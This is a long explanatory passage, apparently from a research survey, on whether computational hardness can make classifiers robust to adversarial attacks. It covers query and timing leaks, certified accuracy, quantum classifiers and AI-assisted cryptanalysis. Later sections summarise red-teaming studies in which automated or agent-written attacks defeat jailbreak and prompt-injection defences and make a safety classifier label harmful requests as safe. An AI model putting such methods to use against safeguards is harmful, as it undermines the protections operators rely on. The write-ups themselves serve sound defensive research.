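An attacker without a suitable model can train one on the target's answers. Głuch and Urbanke based their definition partly on such an attack by Papernot and others, in which the attacker labels a training set by querying the target and then computes adversarial examples on its own copy. The attacker needs queries only to train the copy, which it can then use for any number of inputs, so a limit on queries per input would not stop it. For tasks with a transferable attack, as in the theorem of Głuch and colleagues, the attacker needs no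 queries.

### Timing leaks, extra accounts and similar queries

A service can also leak information beyond the answers it returns. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (Biton, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studies YOLOv3, a program that finds objects in photographs. Its neural network proposes many overlapping boxes around each object, and a second step removes the duplicates. More confident detections produce more boxes and take longer to process, so the response time reveals information about the network's confidence even when the service hides it.

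The correlation between the number of boxes and the processing time was 0.83, and it rose to 0.9 when Biton and colleagues repeated the picture within a larger image. It was only slightly lower when they measured the time over a network. Using these timings, their attack fooled the detector with smaller changes than a standard label-only attack. A service that hides its scores may therefore still leak them. Making every response take the same time would close this leak, though Biton and colleagues discuss the limitations of that approach.

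Most services limit queries per account, but the limit in the theorems applies to all the information an attacker receives. If each account allows 100 queries, an attacker who needs 2,000 can open 20 accounts or work with 19 other people. The per-account limit then only affects how difficult the attack is. It is a real obstacle if every account requires a verified identity, but not if an email address is enough.

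Some defences look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. Attacks such as Sign-OPT send thousands of slightly different versions of the same photograph, which few ordinary users do, so a service could block accounts that send many similar images. This works best against attackers who query only inputs close to the one they want to change. An attacker who trains a copy of the classifier can use unrelated photographs. Legitimate users may also send similar images, such as consecutive frames of a video.

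The success of such a detector against existing attacks is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who know its rule and adapt to it. Głuch and Urbanke note that most heuristic defences have failed against sufficiently strong attackers. The query-complexity bounds avoid this problem because they cover every strategy, but none of them proves that a deployed image classifier can withstand even 1,000 queries.

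### When a query limit is a sound assumption

A query limit can protect a classifier if the model is secret, nobody can build a good surrogate, and the operator can count all the queries that one attacker makes. A bank's fraud detector may meet these conditions. It learns from private transaction records, each query requires a real payment from a verified customer, and the bank blocks accounts after repeated failures. The operator still has to keep response times and error messages from revealing the classifier's score.

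The assumption is unsound for a classifier inside a phone or a car, because the device's owner can query it without limit and may be able to extract its weights. It is also unsound for a public image service that uses a standard architecture and widely available photographs, because good surrogates already exist and 2,000 queries cost little.

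## Whether natural data could contain such structure

An operator has to add a query limit, and a data source has to add a signature. Photographs and emails usually come with nothing added. If an ordinary classifier were more robust against computationally bounded attackers than against unbounded ones, the difference would therefore have to come from the data or from the effect of training on the classifier. Nobody has found such a source of computational hardness in natural data or ruled one out.

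### What the data would need

The signature constructions suggest what to look for. Natural inputs would need a feature with four properties:

1. **Easy to check.** A program that sees only the input can test whether the feature is intact.
2. **Hard to forge on typical inputs.** Starting from a random natural input, no efficient algorithm can find a change within the budget that leads to a wrong label and still passes the check.
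3. **Tied to the label.** An intact feature is evidence for the right answer.
4. **Stable under small changes.** Mild compression or a little noise does not destroy it.

A gap also requires that forgeries exist within the perturbation budget. If none exist, a classifier that uses the feature withstands unbounded attackers too, so its robustness doesn't depend on computational hardness. A defender would prefer that outcome.

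Creating a valid input from scratch may be easy. In Garg and colleagues' construction, anyone can generate a key and sign any image, but doing so close to a given input is hard. So an image generator that can draw a realistic dog does not show that the second property fails for photographs.

These properties describe only one way a gap could arise. Adversarial examples could also be hard to find even when there is no check, as in the classifier with the empty slot for a satisfying assignment.

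### Camera sensor noise

Some pixels of an image sensor always record slightly more light than others. Forensic examiners use this fixed pattern to match photographs to cameras. They average the noise in many photographs from one camera, which cancels the random part, and then look for the remaining pattern in a new photograph.

An attacker with the same photographs can do the same averaging. Suppose the pattern shifts each pixel by about 1 brightness level and random noise shifts it by about 5. Averaging 100 photographs reduces the noise to about 0.5 levels, which leaves a usable copy of the pattern. The attacker can then add this copy to any image file without manufacturing a second sensor with the same pattern, which would be very difficult.

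Most attacks don't even require this. The examiner's test combines weak evidence from millions of pixels, so it tolerates small unrelated changes, including those of an adversarial example. The pattern is also unrelated to the label, because a camera leaves the same pattern on photographs of cats and dogs.

The second and fourth properties can conflict when the data contains sensor noise. A feature that survives every small change also survives the attacker's changes. To be useful, it would have to survive harmless changes such as noise and break under harmful ones, but a classifier that could distinguish them would already have solved most of the problem.

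### Physical regularities of scenes

Shadows, reflections and perspective follow geometric rules. If one lamp lights a scene, a line from any point in a shadow through the point on the object that casts it leads back to the lamp. In a photograph, these lines must all meet at one point, and a program can check this once it has matched the shadow points to the object points. A shadow is also better evidence for the label than sensor noise is, because its outline depends on the object's shape.

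However, an attacker who shifts every pixel by one or two brightness levels leaves the shadows as they were, so the altered photograph passes the check and the classifier can still mislabel the object. The shadow helps only if the classifier uses its outline to determine the label. Even then, the classifier is no more robust against bounded attackers than against unbounded ones. If the perturbation budget is too small to change the outline, using it protects the label against both, and with a larger budget even a bounded attacker can use graphics software to compute a matching shadow in a fraction of a second.

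### Redundancy in language

The sentence "Three dogs were barking" marks the plural in three places. If an attacker changes "were" to "was", a grammar checker can detect the error. But the attacker can use a language model to correct the grammar of the altered text, so passing the check takes little computation.

A text can express the same judgment in several ways. A restaurant review, for example, may praise the food, compliment the staff and promise another visit. An attacker who can change only one word cannot make such a review negative, even with unlimited computing power. As with the repeated label bits in the coding examples, this redundancy makes the label robust but does not create a gap between bounded and unbounded attackers.

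Some text contains deliberate redundancy, such as the check digit at the end of a book's ISBN. The digit can expose typing errors but not forgeries, because anyone can recompute it. To stop a computationally bounded attacker, language would need redundancy that readers can check but only the original writer can produce, and ordinary writing has no known equivalent of a signing key.

### Signatures added at capture

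Content provenance standards supply such a key. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the best-known standard. A camera that follows this standard computes a hash of each photograph, then uses a secret key stored in the camera to sign the hash and details such as the time. Editing software can add its own signed record of later changes.

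A classifier that accepted only photographs with a valid camera signature would resemble the one-key version of the construction by Garg and colleagues. If attackers could not extract a camera's key, the classifier could have a robustness gap on real photographs, but only because an engineer had added the signatures.

The signature certifies where the file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the photograph shows a cat. It does not cover changes made before capture, such as the sticker on the stop sign. An attacker can use a signing camera to photograph an adversarial image on a good screen, and the signed photograph fools the classifier if the adversarial pattern survives.

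If the classifier rejects unsigned photographs, it fails on every natural input from a camera that doesn't sign its pictures, but if it accepts them, an attacker can delete the signature. Provenance signatures therefore work best in closed systems, such as a security camera that sends its pictures to a known server.

### The argument for hope

Garg and colleagues suggest that computational hardness could protect more natural tasks too. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

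1. An attacker can alter a high-dimensional input in exponentially many ways.
2. Cryptography shows that searching such a large space can be infeasible even when each candidate is easy to check.
3. Some trained classifiers seem to resist attacks although nobody can prove that they are robust.
4. For some of these classifiers, adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find.

The first premise follows from arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by up to 8 brightness levels, it has 17 possible settings, which gives about $10^{3780}$ altered images. The second premise is true if one-way functions exist, and the third is an observation about current models.

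The fourth premise is unproved, and the others do not imply it. A hundred names have about $10^{158}$ possible orders, but a computer can sort them alphabetically with fewer than 600 comparisons. Inputs with independent coordinates also allow exponentially many changes, yet Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's efficient attack succeeds on them.

The difficulty of a search depends less on the size of the space than on whether the searcher can recognise partial success. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output as meaningless as that of a random key. But an attacker can use the gradient of most image classifiers to see which partial changes help.

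Some defenses try to deny attackers useful gradients. One method, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the network's output jump so often that its gradients mislead the attacker. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, lists such a network with 18.5 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Further attacks, including a random search that uses no gradients, reduced this to 7.4 percent, so hiding the gradient had not made it infeasible to find inputs that fool the network.

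### The argument against

Degwekar and colleagues expect natural tasks to contain no cryptography. They argue from their theorem about learning:

1. If a task has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task yields a one-way function. Under further conditions, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption.
2. It would be "very surprising" if public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, arose from natural tasks such as classifying images.
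3. Natural tasks that have a robust classifier therefore probably have an efficient way to learn one, which nobody has discovered yet.

The first step is a theorem, although it relies on the strict definition of hard learning described earlier, while the second is an unproved intuition. That intuition is most convincing for public-key encryption, which needs a hidden shortcut for the holder of the private key. Cryptographers have found few problems that have such a shortcut, and most come from highly structured mathematics.

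The intuition is weaker for one-way functions. Multiplication is the standard candidate, and people used it for thousands of years before anyone wanted it for cryptography, so hardness can appear where nobody designed it. But the inputs still have to be chosen suitably, for example as pairs of large primes, and nothing similar is known for photographs.

The argument also concerns the difficulty of learning, whereas a robustness gap concerns the difficulty of attack. If Degwekar and colleagues are right, defenders will eventually be able to train classifiers that withstand even unbounded attackers, and will not need a gap. Adversarial examples for today's classifiers could still be either easy or hard to find. According to the converse theorem of Garg and colleagues, a white-box gap requires only NP problems that are hard on average, with no private key and no solutions known in advance, so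 a natural gap would be less surprising than natural public-key encryption.

Both arguments therefore depend on a central premise that remains unproved. The hopeful argument requires that some natural classifier have adversarial examples that are infeasible to find, while the opposing argument requires that natural tasks lack cryptographic hardness.

Both arguments also use polynomial time as the boundary between easy and hard, which Degwekar and colleagues warn is a coarse measure. If attacking a natural classifier always took a billion times as much computation as running it, that could deter many attackers without yielding a one-way function. Neither argument shows whether such a gap is likely.

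### Certified and attacked accuracy

Measurements on trained networks can limit the possible size of the robustness gap. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the classifier's label stays correct under every change within the budget. Attacked accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after the known attacks. If both are measured on the same network and images with the same budget, the true accuracies against unbounded and efficient attackers lie between them. The robustness gap therefore cannot exceed the difference between attacked and certified accuracy, but it can be much smaller or zero.

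De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured both figures on the same networks. He used certified training, which combines attacked images with provable bounds on the network's output to make the finished network easier to verify. The table gives his averages over six training runs, along with results for the adversarially trained "teacher" network that guided one of the students and for an older certified network from RobustBench. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

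| Network | Budget | Untouched accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.2 points |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, certified training | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 4.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, older certified network | 8/255 | 44.7% | 32.6% | 32.2% | 0.4 points |
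| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% of 500 images | About 42 points |

In the first row, AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for at most 1.4 percent of test images, so computational hardness protects almost none of the images. But the training that made these networks easy to verify may also have made their adversarial examples unusually easy to find.

The teacher has the same architecture as the network in the first row and is more accurate both with and without attacks. Yet De Palma's verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, could not certify a single one of the first 500 test images. For the images that also survived AutoAttack, there are three possible explanations:

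- No adversarial example exists, but the verifier needs more time to prove it.
- An adversarial example exists, and a better efficient attack would find it.
- An adversarial example exists, but no efficient attack can find it.

Only images of the last kind contribute to a robustness gap, and the two accuracy figures cannot show how many there are. Marro and Lombardi used exact search on even smaller networks and found almost none.

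Better attacks still lower the measured accuracy of some networks. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network in second place fell from 75.3 to 73.1 percent under a stronger attack. Another fell from 71.3 to 64.2 percent when researchers added attacks computed on the network it was based on. These adversarial examples already existed, and finding them took a better method rather than unlimited computing power. For most networks on the list, however, the lowest known accuracy is still the one measured with AutoAttack. This could mean that the images these networks still classify correctly have no adversarial examples, or that nobody can find them.

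The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 93.7 percent accuracy on untouched images and 73.7 percent under attack at 8/255. The leaderboard gives no certified accuracy for it, so its accuracy against an attacker with unlimited computation could be as much as 73.7 points lower than its accuracy under the attacks tested. The measurements therefore bound this gap most loosely for the networks with the highest accuracy under attack.

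For full-size ImageNet photographs, the published figures are harder to compare. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that 30 defended networks average 73.1 percent accuracy on untouched images and 46.7 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies 22.4 percent of images with a two-billion-parameter network, but only for changes of Euclidean length at most 1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified figure of 32.7 percent at a length of 1.5. Both lengths are far smaller than 6.1, the approximate length of a change of 4/255 to all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. Subtracting either certified figure from 46.7 would compare different networks under different budgets, so the result would not bound the gap for any of them.

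Running a verifier for days on the teacher's unresolved images could provide more direct evidence. If it found many adversarial examples that every fast attack had missed, that would be the first sign of a gap in a trained image classifier. Researchers would then have to check whether new attacks could find the same examples quickly. If the verifier instead proved most of the images safe, the upper bound on the gap would fall.

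### Quantum classifiers

Protection could also come from the way a classifier processes its input. *Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, *npj Quantum Information*, January 2026) proves that some quantum classifiers resist "classically-armed" attackers, who can alter the ordinary data before a quantum computer encodes it but cannot directly alter the resulting quantum state. The theorems do not limit the attackers' computing power, so they do not establish a robustness gap.

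The classifier first encodes an input $x$ as a quantum state $\psi(x)$. It then applies a trained circuit and measures the result. The average measurement $y(x)$ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign determines the label. Quantum circuits cannot increase the distance between two states, so Dowling and colleagues can prove that an altered input $x'$ keeps its label if

$$\|\psi(x') - \psi(x)\|_1 < |y(x)|$$

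This resembles the certificates of Hu and colleagues, who limit how fast an ordinary network's output can change as its input changes. If the output is 0.5 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, moving the input by less than 0.5 cannot reverse the output's sign.

The strength of the quantum guarantee depends on the encoding. With amplitude encoding, which stores the input values as the components of a single state, shifting every value by 8/255 moves the state by about 0.03, up to a constant factor, whatever the size of the image. Angle encoding uses one qubit for each value, and the same shift moves the state about $\sqrt{N}$ times as far for $N$ values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the state moves by about 1.7. The theorem gives no guarantee at that distance because $|y(x)|$ is at most 1.

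Amplitude encoding needs few qubits but generally requires exponentially deep circuits. The output is a quadratic function of the normalised input values. An ordinary computer could evaluate the same function for a small image with the same guarantee, so this protection does not depend on quantum hardware.

The theorem is also useful only if $|y(x)|$ is not tiny. For random quantum states, $|y(x)|$ is usually tiny and shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Dowling and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the original inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and that the training set is large enough for the circuit.

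Their other results concern larger changes and need stronger assumptions:

| Attack | When the classifier resists it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A large change to a few input values | With amplitude encoding, or if the circuit spreads information slowly | The result for slow circuits assumes nearly random input states, and trained circuits tend to spread information quickly |
| One change that reverses the label of every input | If the circuit is sufficiently chaotic and the encoding handles each qubit separately | The general claim is a conjecture, supported by a theorem for a stricter kind of attack and by small simulations |

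In one simulation, the classifier distinguished handwritten zeros from ones after preprocessing compressed each image to one number per qubit. Attacks that applied the same change to every image became less successful as the circuits grew deeper. But Dowling and colleagues note that a shallow circuit was already accurate on this task, so a defender would have no reason besides robustness to use a deep one.

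They leave for future work how much computation it takes to find attacks, and suggest that this might be connected to how much it takes to simulate the classifier. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) likewise lists features that ordinary computers cannot feasibly compute as a possible source of resistance. Such features could make gradient attacks infeasible for an attacker without a quantum computer. But if the attacker can query the classifier, label-only attacks may still work.

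## Attack cost when the attacker is a capable AI system

Researchers can test a classifier only against the attacks they have, and AI systems now write new ones. An attacker may need computing for each input, skilled labour to design an attack on a new defence, and, if the defence relies on a mathematical assumption, research to break that assumption. AI systems have made the labour much cheaper. They have also weakened some cryptographic schemes, but no independently checked result makes a scheme in use easier to break. They reduce the computing needed for each input mainly by finding better algorithms.

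The concrete definition of robustness counts the operations an attack performs, but not the effort of devising it. A classifier that is safe only because nobody has made the effort to write the attack therefore has no concrete security, and it stops being safe once an AI system can write the attack overnight.

### Computing for each input

Cryptographers measure security in bits. A signature scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known forgery takes about $2^{128}$ operations. Suppose the largest budget available to any attacker is $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, or about $2^{89}$, and grows fivefold every year. Each year then removes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, from the scheme's margin. The margin is now about 39 bits, which would last

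$$\frac{128 - \log_2(5 \times 10^{26})}{\log_2 5} \approx \frac{39.3}{2.32} \approx 17 \text{ years}$$

These figures only illustrate the scale. Each step of a forgery takes many elementary operations, which adds to the margin. A budget that grew fivefold every year for 17 years would be hundreds of billions of times larger, so growth would probably slow before then. But a better forgery algorithm could remove many bits of security at once. The defender can easily gain time, because a scheme with 256 bits of security would last another 55 years at the same growth rate.

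Attacks on neural networks take far less computation. For many image classifiers, the attacker needs little more than a gradient. Language models take more work because the attacker has to choose words and cannot adjust them gradually. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method that makes 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens, or word fragments. A query limit could stop this method unless the attacker has the model's weights.

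*Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms written by AI agents, allowed $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or about $2^{58}$, for each attack on a model with 20 billion parameters. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would take five minutes to run one. The budget of $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations would be enough for about 1.7 billion such attacks.

If a defence costs a few thousand dollars to break, attackers can already afford to break it without waiting for more powerful computers. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on the amount of computation an attack requires, but they distinguish cryptographic-scale hardness from a few days of GPU time. In their view, a defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours offers no true complexity-theoretic security.

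### Labour to attack a new defence

Published attacks often fail against a new defence until someone adapts them to it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this for image classifiers. Each task gives an AI agent the code for a defence and a description, such as the paper that introduced it. The agent has to produce adversarial examples that defeat the defence. A computer can score the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

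The researchers searched 612,495 papers and found 46 whose defences they could run, with 51 implementations in total. They added 24 published defences that a Google self-study course had rewritten in short, clean code.

An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the course defences but only 13 percent of the real-world ones. The agent that did best on the real-world defences broke 21 percent of them and 54 percent of the course defences. The gap between the two sets of defences suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with messy research code, which gives a classifier little lasting protection.

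The benchmark has no direct human baseline, because no team of experts attempted all 51 implementations under the same conditions. However, Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences. Researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defence publishable, so attack papers tend to break around ten at once.

These scores are now old, so they are best read as a lower limit on what current systems can do. *Claudini* still cites 21 and 75 percent as the best results, although its own experiments use much newer models. Later models may also have seen published attacks on some of these defences during training. This seemed to matter little in 2025, when giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

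Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. The attacker may write almost any text, so there is no perturbation budget in the earlier sense. Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

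Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted part of the prompt. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search in which a language model suggested changes succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 human participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. Participants succeeded in every scenario, and the researchers concluded that people were still better than automated methods at finding such attacks.

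The agents in *Claudini* wrote algorithms that search for prompts, whereas in the searches above a language model wrote the individual prompts itself. The researchers gave the agents 33 published methods and a scoring program with a fixed computing budget, and let them propose, test and revise new methods. The published methods serve as the human baseline.

| Target | Best published method | Best method written by an agent |
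|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which labels messages as safe or unsafe | 47.5% of 40 harmful requests | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, which is trained to resist prompt injections | 82% of 50 instructions, after automatic tuning | 100% |

The first target is a classifier, and a successful attack makes it label a harmful request as safe. Each of the two runs against it consisted of 100 experiments, each with a budget of $10^{15}$ operations. The experiments in one run therefore took about $10^{17}$ operations, a third of the budget for a single final attack. This excludes the computing used by the agent itself. For the second target, the agents developed their methods on other models and a different task, so they needed no access to the defence they later broke.

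The agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning parts of attacks that people had already published, and they rarely produced new ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a lowest loss of 2.12 when it started with only one published method and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33. Labour costs have therefore fallen most for defences that resemble ones people have already attacked. A defence based on a new idea might last longer, but nobody can tell in advance how long.

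Classifiers are suited to automated attacks because an agent can see its partial progress, which it could not do when forging a signature. AI systems can also speed up progress on the mathematics behind the signature scheme.

### Research on cryptographic assumptions

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, a survey from March 2026, said that language models could not attack the mathematics of ciphers and could only find errors in the code that implements them. That claim was out of date by July, when Anthropic published attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

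The more important attack was on HAWK, one of the nine signature schemes in the third round of NIST's competition. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and checking the attack took a total of 60 hours and about $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this type of cryptography. For the small test version, HAWK-256, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations. At 2.3 bits a year, growth in computing power would take 11 years to give an attacker the same advantage.

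HAWK's larger versions remain impractical to attack, and the attack's running time is still exponential. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack also built on work by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, who had shown how a certain kind of symmetry would weaken HAWK, and the model found one. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), stresses that the model used well-known tools and no fundamentally new mathematics. The agents in *Claudini* made progress in the same way.

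The attack on HAWK is well established. Anyone can run it on the test version in a few hours, and Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK's designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route.

Anthropic's second attack targets a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, with 7 rounds instead of the usual 10. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, a gain of 8 to 10 bits. Green puts the remaining work at $2^{89}$ cipher operations, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ chosen messages. Nobody can run such an attack, so people have to check the argument on paper. Anthropic reports that the model found the attack in a week and that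 two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models more systematically. Each of its 191 tasks is a security game like the one for classifiers. The model submits a program, and the benchmark runs it against a challenger with fresh secrets, so no human has to judge the result. The models broke 32 to 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Of the 142 schemes without known practical attacks, they broke 6 to 12 at full strength.

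Some of these attacks were new. Two models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a candidate from an earlier NIST competition, with the same two queries. But most of the 142 schemes are rejected candidates that received little scrutiny, and some attacks exploited gaps in a scheme's specification. Fluri and colleagues describe both the 142 schemes and a further set of widely used ciphers as far from solved.

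### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie ML-DSA, NIST's main signature standard, and ML-KEM, its standard for agreeing on encryption keys. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in time $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed. For $n = 1{,}024$, ignoring hidden constants, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{100}$, whereas $2^n$ is $2^{1024}$.

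With the constants included, the algorithm is useless at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it needs far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM, much more than the best earlier attacks need. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the group as a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. The speedup appears only as $n$ grows, whereas both standards keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components.

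The result still matters for classifiers protected by signatures. The attack is too slow to count as efficient, but Garg and colleagues assumed exponential hardness to get very short signatures. If the defender based those signatures on these lattice problems, with $n$ as the security parameter, the quantum attack would violate that assumption.

In a footnote, the Cryptography Incident Review Group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. The attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3SAT takes exponential time. The group does not assess this work. If the refutation is correct, it is directly relevant to the hardness of the formulas in several of the theorems above. But it would not show that P equals NP, and one-way functions could still exist.

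The evidence behind the main results varies a good deal:

| Target | In use? | Reported result | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | No | Work reduced from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations | HAWK's designers; anyone can run the code |
| SpoC | No | Full key recovered with two queries | The benchmark, by rerunning the attack |
| AES with 7 of 10 rounds | Only the full cipher | 200 to 800 times faster, still infeasible | Anthropic, in consultation with academics |
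| LEA, another cipher, with 13 of 24 rounds | Only the full cipher is a standard | Key recovered in under an hour on a desktop computer | Anthropic, which called the result preliminary in July |
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM | Yes | Faster only at sizes far beyond those in use, on a quantum computer | Review group, for the cost at current sizes |

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic released a version of the main lattice claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such a check covers only the theorem as written, so an expert still has to confirm that it is the one that matters.

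Other claims have much less support. In the days before the lattice papers appeared, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, which protects much of the internet's traffic. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the new results do not affect RSA. Birch points out that a list of 376 mathematics papers by OpenAI includes none on cryptography. Their absence is weak evidence either way, because a company might not publish a working attack. The review group has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each.

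According to Anthropic, the AI system Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. A classifier that checks signatures also depends on such code, so an attacker who finds an error in it may be able to fool the classifier without forging a signature.

Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against ciphers such as AES, which have a deliberately messy structure that is hard to untangle. This favours the defender in the signature constructions, because signatures need only one-way functions. The constructions would still work in Minicrypt, Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. A cautious defender could choose the hash-based SLH-DSA despite its long signatures.

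### When defenders gain from the same systems

Defenders can use the same AI systems to look for weaknesses first. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Degwekar and Nakkiran on robust classification, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since only failed attacks can build trust in it. HAWK's weakness was found before anyone had adopted the scheme. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's four lattice papers increased the company's confidence in lattices without the extra structure that makes ML-DSA efficient.

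AI also makes it faster to build replacements. In the talk *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a cryptographer estimates that implementing three new schemes would have taken five times longer without AI. Models are less reliable at producing the formal descriptions that security proofs require. The best score in *CrypFormBench* (2026) was 48.7 out of 100, although it came from Claude 3.5, an old model.

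These tools help most when the defender has a security parameter to raise. If a new attack cuts the computation needed for forgery by a factor of 1,000, adding ten bits of security restores the original difficulty. Even the attack on HAWK, which halved the effective key size, can be countered simply by doubling the key size. That would have made HAWK too inefficient to be worth adopting, but its designers could calculate the loss of efficiency and decide whether to accept it.

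Patching a classifier against the latest attack does not make the next one more expensive to find. Suppose it costs a defender $10,000 to retrain a model after each attack, and an attacker $3,000 to find a new one. If AI makes both ten times cheaper, they cost $1,000 and $300, and the attacker can still afford every round. For example, Meta-SecAlign was trained against known attacks, but this did not stop the methods that the agents in *Claudini* had developed on other models.

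Fixing an error in a cryptographic library removes that error for good, and a defender with a capable AI system may find most of the others before attackers do. But removing a neural network's known adversarial examples leaves many more, because they are not a short list of separate errors. A proof of robustness does last, and tools such as the verifier that Claude Code wrote can help produce one, but a classifier with such a proof does not need computational hardness.

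A good security parameter helps only if the defender can change it in time. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US agencies have until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, but Mythos Preview needed only 60 hours for HAWK. The review group therefore recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

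Operators can replace a classifier much faster than a signature standard, but no available replacement is known to multiply the computation an attack requires. For language models, increasing the length of reasoning may come closest. GPT-OSS-Safeguard reasons before it gives a label, and *Claudini* describes attacks designed to make it skip that step.
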